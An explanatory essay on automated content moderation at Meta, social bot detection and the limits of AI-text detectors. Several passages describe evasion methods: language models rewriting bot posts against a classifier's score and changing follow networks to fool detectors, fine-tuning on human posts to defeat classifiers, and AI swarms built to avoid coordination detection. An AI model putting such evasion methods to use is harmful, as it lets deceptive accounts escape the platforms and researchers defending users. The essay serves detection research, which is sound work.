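Zuckerberg's 99% is a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the platform found before a user reported them. It is easy to confuse with the share of all violating posts that the platform removes, which is much harder to measure because it requires an estimate of how many posts the platform missed. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to violating posts, so a hateful post seen by a million people counts far more than one seen by ten.

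In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal documents, and very different figures for hate speech appeared within weeks of each other.

| Measure | What it counts | Figure for Facebook in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Removed posts that the company found first, as a share of all removed posts | Over 97% |
| Share removed | Hate speech that the company removed, as a share of all hate speech | 3% to 5% (internal estimate) |
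| Prevalence | Views of hate speech, as a share of all views | About 0.05% |

A platform can have a high proactive rate, remove a small share of hateful posts, and have a low prevalence of hate speech, all at once. Suppose people publish 100,000 hateful posts on a platform in a month. The platform removes 4,000 of them, and its software found 3,880 of those before anyone complained. The proactive rate is 97% and the share removed is 4%. If hateful posts receive 5 million of the month's 10 billion views, prevalence is 0.05%.

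CNN (2021) described the internal estimate as the share of hate speech that Facebook removed. *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox Business, instead reported that the automated systems removed posts that had generated 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Either way, Facebook left most of it up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) compared the estimate with Zuckerberg's testimony a year earlier that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found.

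A company can also raise its proactive rate without improving its software. If software finds 900 of the 1,000 posts a company removes and user reports lead to the other 100, the rate is 90%. If the company neglects the reports and removes only 28 posts because of them, the rate rises to 97%, even though it is removing fewer posts. According to the Journal, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful than it was.

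In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, replied that it was wrong to focus on removals. Facebook deleted a post automatically only when it was very confident that the post was hate speech, because a lower threshold would also remove posts by people describing or condemning abuse they had suffered. When it was less sure, it could show the post to fewer people. A spokesman, Andy Stone, made the same objection to the 3% to 5% estimate, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021). Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate did not show what Facebook missed. He preferred prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, and credited AI with a significant portion of the drop.

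Rosen had a good argument for prevalence, which comes closest to measuring what users experience. But 0.05% is an average across all of Facebook, and the total is still large. At that rate, someone who saw 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days, and two billion such users would see it a combined 200 million times a day. The Journal also reported that Facebook did not punish the accounts behind posts it only showed less often.

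Facebook's own staff were pessimistic about whether AI could recognize hate speech. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated removals covered 2% of hate-speech views and that it would be very difficult to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term. The 2021 estimate of 3% to 5% was higher but still far below that range. One reason, according to Fortune (2021), is that AI works best on data that changes little over time, and hate speech keeps changing.

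### When platforms sent reviewers home

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a rough test of moderation with fewer people. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many reviewers home and relied more on software. YouTube's published figures show what happened next:

| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
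| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed, up from 0.7% in the earlier quarter. Many creators never appeal, so the share of mistakes was probably higher in both quarters. YouTube had chosen to accept more wrongful removals so that fewer harmful videos would stay up, so the results reflect a low threshold for removal as well as the limits of its software. Within months, the company was bringing human reviewers back.

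Facebook's results varied by type of content. It acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first, and credited better automation in several languages. Over the same period, action on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million pieces to about 900,000, because the company relied heavily on people for those decisions. Facebook could not always offer appeals, so its low number of reversals is a poor measure of the software's accuracy.

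Lockdowns changed what people posted, and both companies were adjusting their software at the time, so this was not a clean experiment. But it showed that, in 2020, taking people out of moderation could lead to too many removals in one category and too few in another.

### Languages with too few reviewers

A classifier learns from posts that people have labeled, so a company with few reviewers in a language will struggle to build a good classifier for it. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, an Associated Press story based on Haugen's documents, describes failures in Afghanistan and India. In Afghanistan, Facebook had no bank of local slurs, so it could not build filters to catch the worst posts. In India, moderators never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group because the company's staff and filters were not equipped for Hindi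 and Bengali.

Facebook often removed too much Arabic content. It found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that people appealed. During the 2021 war in Gaza, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa after confusing the Jerusalem mosque with a terrorist group. Arabic was Facebook's third most common language, so having many users did not ensure good moderation. Arabic has about 30 dialects, and most of the moderators were Moroccans, who struggled with many of the other dialects.

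Global averages can hide such failures. Suppose only half of a platform's removals are correct in a language that accounts for 1% of removals, while 91% are correct in all other languages. About 90.6% of the platform's removals would still be correct overall.

### Meta cuts back in 2025

In January 2025, less than two years into the window Zuckerberg had forecast, Meta reduced its use of AI to look for hate speech. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes" (EMARKETER, *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, 2025). Meta's software would focus on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and the company would rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

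Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said US enforcement mistakes had fallen by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

Part of that improvement comes from removing fewer posts, since a company that removes half as many with the same accuracy will make half as many wrongful removals. Meta also reported in the first quarter that prevalence was largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. If so, many of the earlier removals may have had little effect on what people saw. But Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in the same month, so some posts that would have counted as violations in 2024 no longer did.

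Meta cut back its automated search for hate speech because it decided that the search's errors did too much harm. Anyone who had counted on the search lost part of that protection without attackers having to defeat it.

### Language models take over reviews

Meta changed direction again in March 2026, when it announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). These models have a broad grasp of language before any moderation training, which should help with satire, slang and new code words. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta trains them on past decisions by human reviewers, so they could also learn some of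 the reviewers' mistakes.

Meta reported several gains from early tests:

- The models stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no existing team had caught.
- They found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports of accounts impersonating the most frequently copied celebrities fell by over 80%.

Meta also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its previous tools covered about 80 languages. It gave no error rates by language. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company promised to switch to AI-first enforcement only where the models had consistently beaten its existing systems in all tests.

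The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that by June language models had replaced about half of human moderation requests, and that Meta planned to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also reports the 50% figure, but its title presents the 90% as a share of staff, while The Decoder describes it as a share of review requests for some content.

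Meta's broadest claim is that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10% more violations. That is a useful gain, especially if the models are cheaper, but they would still make 870 mistakes for every 1,000 that human reviewers make on the same posts.

### How often Meta removes the wrong post

In late 2025, Meta began publishing precision, the share of removals that were correct. The company estimates it by having people relabel a sample of removed posts, according to its *Precision* (2025). *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

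About one in ten removals was therefore wrong by Meta's own count. Meta also points out that it wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand posts, but this is mostly because it removes less than 1% of all posts. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 570,000 a day combined. Precision also leaves out everything that Meta failed to remove.

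Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, gives some evidence of how much moderation misses. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credited language models for the drop. Prevalence stayed about the same for most other kinds of violation, so the clearest improvement was not in hate speech, the subject of Zuckerberg's forecast.

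Changes in measurement can also cause small changes in reported prevalence. In late 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta also announced in that update that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models both moderate posts and label the samples, they could make the same mistakes in both tasks, and Meta would undercount its errors.

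Outside checks are still at an early stage. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, has had confidential early access to the new system. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asked for public comments for a forthcoming report. It listed sarcasm, humor and coded language among the known difficulties for language models, and raised the question of whether the models can be trusted in a crisis.

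Several Meta employees told the Guardian in November that layoffs had left "skeleton teams" and that the models often removed harmless posts, particularly in languages other than English, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). The group Repro Uncensored documented 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Bot Mutiny notes that nobody has shown how many of these takedowns involved AI. Meta said it made most of the takedowns in Brazil to comply with court orders or electoral rules.

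Meta has also reportedly left harmful posts up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, says that Futurism found AI-generated videos of child abuse that stayed online even after users reported them. These cases show that Meta's moderation can fail on AI-generated material even when users flag it, but they do not give an overall error rate.

### Scam ads and the cost of enforcement

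In 2018, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University told Scientific American that Facebook's willingness to change mattered more than its ability to build the technology. He doubted that removing all inflammatory content was in the interest of a company whose business depended on sensational material. Fraudulent advertising tests that argument more clearly because the platform earns money directly from the ads it should reject.

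Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and found 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is another proactive rate, so it does not measure how many scam ads ran.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Reuters also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and that it charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices.

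The choice of cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm from letting a fraudster continue, and C the cost of banning an honest advertiser. Banning is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

The two sides are equal when C is 19 times H at a cut-off of 95%, and when C is 4 times H at 80%. A wrongful ban can badly hurt a small business, so a high cut-off doesn't prove bad faith. But users bear most of the losses from fraud, while Meta loses revenue from every ban. A company that counts mainly its own costs will choose a higher cut-off than one that also counts the victims' losses, even with the same detector.

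Other evidence points to incentives. According to Reuters, in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta said this was not a hard limit. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scams and other banned content had made up 19% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue, and that a team working on ads from China cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, and the share rose to 16% by mid-2025. If those figures are right, Meta had the means to reduce the problem considerably and stopped using some of them.

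Stone accused Reuters of misrepresenting the facts. Reportify's *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* quotes him as saying that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. The drop could reflect fewer scams, though people may also report less when they see little result.

Inaccurate detection is still part of the problem. Scammers change their methods, and a threat report by Meta (2026) describes scam operations in Southeast Asia that seem to have moved to new countries under sustained enforcement. In a broader test of its new AI, Meta reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. More accurate software would also make enforcement cheaper, because Meta would lose less revenue from honest advertisers when it lowered its cut-off.

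## Can bot detectors find accounts run by language models?

Someone with a thousand fake accounts can keep every post within a platform's rules and still make a scam or a political opinion look popular. So bot detectors examine accounts. Researchers call an account a social bot if software at least partly controls it, and many social bots are harmless.

### How Botometer scored an account

Early results were encouraging. In 2015, DARPA ran a four-week contest to find bots that were trying to influence a discussion of vaccination on Twitter. Teams gained a point for each bot they found and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess, according to *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (2016). *AI-Powered Social Bots* (2017) reports that one team found all 39 bots without a false alarm. One clue was that the bots' sentiment varied less than people's.

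The best-known public detector, Botometer, came from Indiana University. It opened in May 2014 as BotOrNot and handled more than a million requests in under two years (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). By 2022 it was answering about 250,000 queries a day.

*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) explains how Botometer worked. The program collected an account's 200 most recent tweets and tweets that mentioned it, then computed more than 1,000 features covering the account's profile, friends, network position, timing of activity, language and sentiment. A random forest, a large set of decision rules learned from labeled accounts, voted on whether the account was more like the bots or the people in the training data. The votes produced a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot, although users often read it that way.

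The fourth version had an AUC of 0.99 on its developers' own labeled accounts. The developers knew that bots would change and expected regular upgrades with new training data to keep the tool accurate. Social scientists used it to measure how much of a public debate was automated. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) cites one such estimate, that social bots posted 19% of tweets during the 2016 US presidential election. Twitter itself stated in a securities filing that bots made up about 8.5% of its users.

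### False alarms and lost data

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer's third version in 2019 on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy for a person to classify, such as those of US and German legislators and self-declared bots. The rest came from a collection that Botometer's developers had labeled by hand and used to train the tool. Botometer's overall AUC was 0.85.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then reweighted the sample so that 15% of accounts were bots, an estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a cut-off of 0.76 from an earlier study. Only 59% of the accounts Botometer flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of the bots. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 2.5% of human accounts. With the same error rates and Twitter's own figure of 8.5% bots, about 43% of flagged accounts would be bots. When the human accounts all belonged to German politicians, only 24% of flagged accounts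 were bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the accounts of the 27 politicians Botometer had flagged and found signs of automation in one, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others were largely inactive.

The scores also changed from day to day. Over three months, the scores of 27% of the bots in the main self-declared group crossed the cut-off at least once, so two researchers who collected data in different weeks could have counted different accounts as bots.

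In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found none that were. Botometer's developers accused some critics of picking small groups of accounts with unusually high error rates. They also acknowledged that researchers have no agreed definition of a social bot, which makes this dispute hard to settle. The test on legislators largely avoids that problem, but it covers only Botometer's third version. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser wrote that the fourth performed better overall.

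Twitter then cut off the data that upgrades depended on. From March 2023 it charged researchers more than $40,000 a month for access, according to Horizons' *Twitter now demands money from researchers for data access*. OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, Botometer's documentation, says that since June 2024 the tool has offered only scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, so it cannot assess accounts opened after that data was collected. Botometer stopped working on new accounts because Twitter changed its terms, regardless of how language models had affected its accuracy.

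### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of bots that appeared to use ChatGPT. Before access ended, Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when refusing a request, because a careless operator might let a bot post the refusal. The search returned 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three-quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

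Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer collected every account that linked to any of them, 1,140 in all, and named the network fox8 after one of the sites. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency, posted stolen selfies, and replied to and retweeted one another.

With the midpoint of its scale as the threshold, Botometer caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT existed, and each account looked ordinary on its own, with an average of 74 followers and a mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. The network as a whole looked much less natural. Its members followed one another in unusually similar numbers, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group. Yang and Menczer measured these patterns after they had identified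 the accounts, so they did not show that searching for such patterns would have found fox8.

Yang and Menczer also tried text detectors. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets in which ChatGPT had identified itself. The classifier that OpenAI later withdrew did better. When they averaged its scores for each account and used the known labels to choose the best cut-off, it reached an F1 score of 84% on a dataset that was half bots. But the same cut-off flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%). They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms came from people with one or two very short tweets, since "thank you" and "amen" were enough to exceed the cut-off.

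Researchers found fox8 through refusals that its operator could have removed with a simple keyword filter. The detectors had therefore failed to catch a careless operator, and researchers had no comparable way to find one who filtered out the refusals.

### Language models as detectors and evaders

Language models can also improve detection. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained ChatGPT on the profiles, posts and connections of 1,000 labeled accounts. On one standard dataset, it reached an F1 score of 92%, compared with 89% for the best earlier detector. On a second dataset, it reached 79%, compared with 73%.

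The same team then used language models to disguise the bots in the first dataset. A model rewrote each bot's posts repeatedly, using a classifier's score as feedback, and suggested accounts to follow or unfollow. Changing whom the bots followed reduced detection the most, cutting one network-based detector's F1 score from 77% to 54%. The team's own combined detector was 90% accurate before the changes, and its accuracy never fell below 85%. Both datasets date from 2022 or earlier, and Feng and colleagues could not test newer bots because X (formerly Twitter) had ended academic access.

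Later researchers have often had to simulate the bots. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes bots designed to form a realistic social network as well as write like people. Detectors that analyze connections between accounts had F1 scores of 85% to 95% on older datasets, but only 60% to 70% on this simulated one. The designers of a simulation control more of the network than a real operator does, because real users decide whom to follow. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on network position now that text has become less useful for detecting bots.

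Two other papers from 2026 favor behavior over text. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) advises platforms to check that their detectors would still work if text no longer helped identify bots. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) measures how far a program can compress an account's sequence of posts, replies and reposts. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones, so an account on a fixed routine stands out even if every post is original.

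The best recent result nevertheless comes from text. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. For each message, the model received the conversation so far and a description of the user. In half the conditions, it also received the user's past replies in similar discussions. The team trained classifiers on pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages and tested them on fox8, which they had not used in training.

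On single fox8 tweets, the classifiers' AUC was only about 0.72. When the team averaged the scores of all of an account's tweets, the best classifier reached 0.989, and 20 tweets per account were enough for about 0.97. Errors on individual tweets partly cancel out in an average, so a detector can be much more accurate on accounts than on single posts.

This improves on the tools of 2023, but it arrived three years after the botnet. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their classifiers may struggle with today's bots, since fox8 used older models and its bots had revealed themselves. In their own data, messages were harder to detect when they came from the larger model or were written with the user's past replies as a guide. They advise against using the classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

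### AI swarms and evidence from real networks

If a single account shows few signs of automation, a detector can look for accounts that act together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that coordination will become harder to detect too. The article appeared in Science on January 22, 2026, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Russians are coming, the Russians are coming* (2026).

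Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. Under this definition, the agents also adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Coordination detectors usually look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, but agents in a swarm can post at different hours, write in different styles and join conversations that suit their individual personas.

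Filippo Menczer, a co-author of both this article and the fox8 study, is somewhat more hopeful about detection. In Stuff (2026), he writes that agents with a common objective often leave patterns in their timing, their movement through a network and the direction of their stories. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models make it easy to avoid cruder signals, such as many accounts pushing the same content at once. Real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a sensitive detector could flag citizens who organized themselves.

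Even a large network of fake accounts may not persuade many people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could remove some limits of human-run campaigns, but they present this as a conditional forecast.

Measured cases are scarce. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines one from February 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments, nearly all of them on a single day. The paper attributes the four accounts to one human operator, partly because of a median gap of 12 seconds in their activity. Timing helped link the accounts, but the operator had made little effort to hide, and because the network was for AI agents, nobody had to tell bots from people.

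Elections have produced larger claims with weaker evidence. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports one company's estimate that, at times during Georgia's race for governor, up to one in four replies on X came from inauthentic accounts. The company relied on its own classification, so the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on how often it mistook genuine replies for fake ones. If it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine replies and caught every fake one, it would report 25% when the true share was about 17%.

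Many bots don't need to hold a conversation. Before the US midterm elections, Russian operators used such bots to inflate view counts on fabricated videos, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

### What platforms can see

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 accounts from 20 phones, and a language model gives each account its own interests, writing style and posting hours. A researcher who can see only the posts may take them for the work of 1,000 unrelated people. The platform has other evidence, which a language model can't disguise by writing better. It can see that 50 accounts share each phone, and it has internet addresses, recovery phone numbers, failed logins and, for advertisers and subscribers, payment details.

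Login records could have helped Twitter detect fox8. Most of its accounts were more than seven years old, which made them look established. If the operator had bought the accounts, Twitter could have seen a sudden change of device or country.

Operators can rent more phones and route their traffic through home internet connections, but they have to pay for each group of accounts they want to keep separate. Platforms have to allow for families, schools and offices, where many honest people share a connection. Platforms still have better data than outsiders, so they should detect more bots with fewer false alarms.

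Platforms may have less reason to detect fake accounts because, as Schroeder and colleagues note, these accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They propose continuous monitoring for coordinated activity, with public audits and access for independent researchers. They expect this to make swarms of fake accounts more expensive and easier to discover, but not to stop all of them.

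### Verifying people or charging for accounts

Platforms could instead require proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different real person. The check might use an identity document, a biometric scan or a cryptographic credential from an organization that has already verified the person. Better writing doesn't help a bot pass, so this defense doesn't have to improve each time language models do.

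Verifying the person who holds an account does not establish who writes the posts. A verified person can let a language model run the account or sell it to someone else, and criminals can hijack it. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that millions of people online have no identification and that biometrics create privacy risks.

Their most serious objection concerns people who need anonymity to speak safely, such as dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. If a platform keeps a record connecting an account to a legal name, a government can demand it and a hacker can steal it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously. In one version, an outside organization would check the person, and the platform would receive proof of the check but no name. Users would have to trust that organization unless the cryptography also prevented it from linking the person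 to the account.

A fee instead makes it expensive to run many accounts. At $1 a month, one user would pay $12 a year, while an operator with 10,000 accounts would pay $120,000. That would stop campaigns whose accounts earn less than the fee. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of a purchased Reddit upvote at 2 cents. At that price, an account that sold 100 votes a month would earn $2, enough to cover a $1 fee. A well-funded political operation might pay far more. Even a small fee could also exclude poor users, and paying by card reveals a name.

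Reddit combines detection with verification by asking an account to prove that a person is behind it only when it already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown. This protects most users' privacy, but a bot that avoids suspicion is never asked for proof.

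## Why do detectors lose ground to generators that adapt?

Detectors of fake video, AI-written text and bots have all done well on familiar material and much worse on new generators or disguised output. One explanation is that post-hoc detectors must eventually fail because they rely on differences between human and generated content, and better generators should leave fewer of them.

### A ceiling on accuracy

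Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into a theorem in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* The theorem uses the total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For any set of texts, the share of AI output that falls in the set may differ from the share of human writing that does. TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if people and the generator are equally likely to write every text, and 1 if they never write the same one.

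The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Applying that limit at every cut-off gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most AI texts any detector can catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

More computing power or training data can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it. The proof uses nothing specific to language, so it also covers images, voices and video.

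But the theorem gives no value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues had to assume that TV falls as models advance to conclude that detection will keep getting harder. They supported the assumption with two small experiments. In one, small neural networks learned an artificial language with three-token sequences. The other compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, after collapsing the vocabulary into five groups. Larger models came closer to the original text in both, but neither experiment closely resembles a modern chatbot answering a question.

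Newer test results provide a better check. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, the total variation distance between the AI and human texts in that test must be at least about 0.97. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon both reached that level on unaltered text in the comparison by Desai and colleagues. In late 2026, ordinary chatbot prose and human prose still overlapped very little, so the theorem allowed almost perfect detection.

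### What developers train chatbots to do

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word of mostly human text, which pushes its output toward human writing. But in post-training they reward answers that people find helpful and polished, and the output becomes less like human writing again.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how base models and their post-trained versions continued the same human-written openings. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations but only 9.2% of the base-model ones. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps with Pangram and GPTZero.

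Base models may still leave traces that these products don't check for. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector that was 97.3% accurate on text from one base model, though it was even more accurate on the post-trained versions.

Generated text shows signs of slowly converging with human writing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) sorts models into three generations and tests them as both generators and detectors. The accuracy of second-generation detectors fell from about 62% on older generators to 58% on the newest. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, still averaged 99.2%.

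Generated text converges on human writing much faster when someone aims for it. *When Detection Fails* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on human social media posts, and a classifier's accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points, even though the classifier was trained on the same kind of text. The assumption behind the pessimistic forecast therefore describes today's commercial chatbots poorly, but it is reasonable for people trying to avoid detection.

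### One essay or 400 posts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a defender often has more than one text. If the two distributions differ at all, enough independent samples from the same source will bring the AUC as close to 1 as the defender wants. The number needed is proportional to 1/TV².

Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a generator's posts and 45% of human posts, and nothing else distinguishes the two. TV is then 0.1. A platform that accepts 1% false positives can catch barely more than 1% of AI-run accounts from a single post. If it counts the phrase across 100 posts from each account, it catches over a third of them, and across 400 posts about 95%. If the gap were half as large, the platform would need 1,600 posts per account to catch about 95%.

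In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) built a tool that rewrites text to imitate a particular person's style. Its output evaded every detector they tried when the detectors had only one document. As the number of documents from the same source grew, the detectors could again distinguish the output from human writing.

The reply has conditions of its own, and real accounts often fail to meet them:

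- **Mixed authorship.** If an account's owner writes half the posts, the gap in the example is halved, and the platform needs four times as many. A proof in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) has the same dependence on the human share.
- **Dependent samples.** A thousand versions of one sales pitch contain much less evidence than a thousand unrelated posts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a version of the result for related samples, which requires more of them.
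- **A moving target.** The result assumes that the generator's distribution stays fixed, whereas Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, show that in theory repeated rewriting can keep moving it toward human writing.

A more basic difficulty is that an account's posts come from one person, not from people in general. Chakraborty and colleagues compare a generator with a single human distribution. Schnell argues in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that no such distribution exists, because a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently. If 5% of people use the phrase in the example as often as the generator does, collecting more of their posts will only make the platform more confident in a false accusation. The platform would have to find other differences between these people's writing and the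 generator's.

Platforms, review sites and publishers with regular contributors often have many samples from one source, but a teacher with an essay, a journalist with a leaked recording or a person answering a phone call has only one. A longer item helps, but less than its length suggests. For example, a ten-second video has hundreds of frames, but they all show the same scene from the same generator.

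### New generators fall outside the training data

Many failures happen well below the theoretical ceiling because the detector has not learned differences that exist between human and AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno measured this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), using 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. They had each abstract rewritten by 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, about one every seven weeks. They then trained detectors on different sets of rewrites, with cut-offs that wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts.

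Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version.

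Detectors therefore declined unevenly with age. Most generator releases did little damage and two did a great deal, so a detector that has survived several releases may still fail at the next. A change in subject matter can also make detectors less accurate. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that detectors with high accuracy on one collection did much worse when the topic or the generator changed.

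Retraining with the new version added to the training data fixed most of the problem, bringing the median detection rate to 99.3%. Defenders also have an advantage because, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes, they can query AI systems and study their output. They can start on the day a public model is released, but they can't do this with a model that someone has fine-tuned in private.

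### Broader coverage brings more false alarms

A new detector can't simply replace the old one, because people go on using older models. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Developers eventually retire hosted models, but nobody can recall Muse-Glimmer or any other model with public weights, so detectors have to cover those models for as long as people use them.

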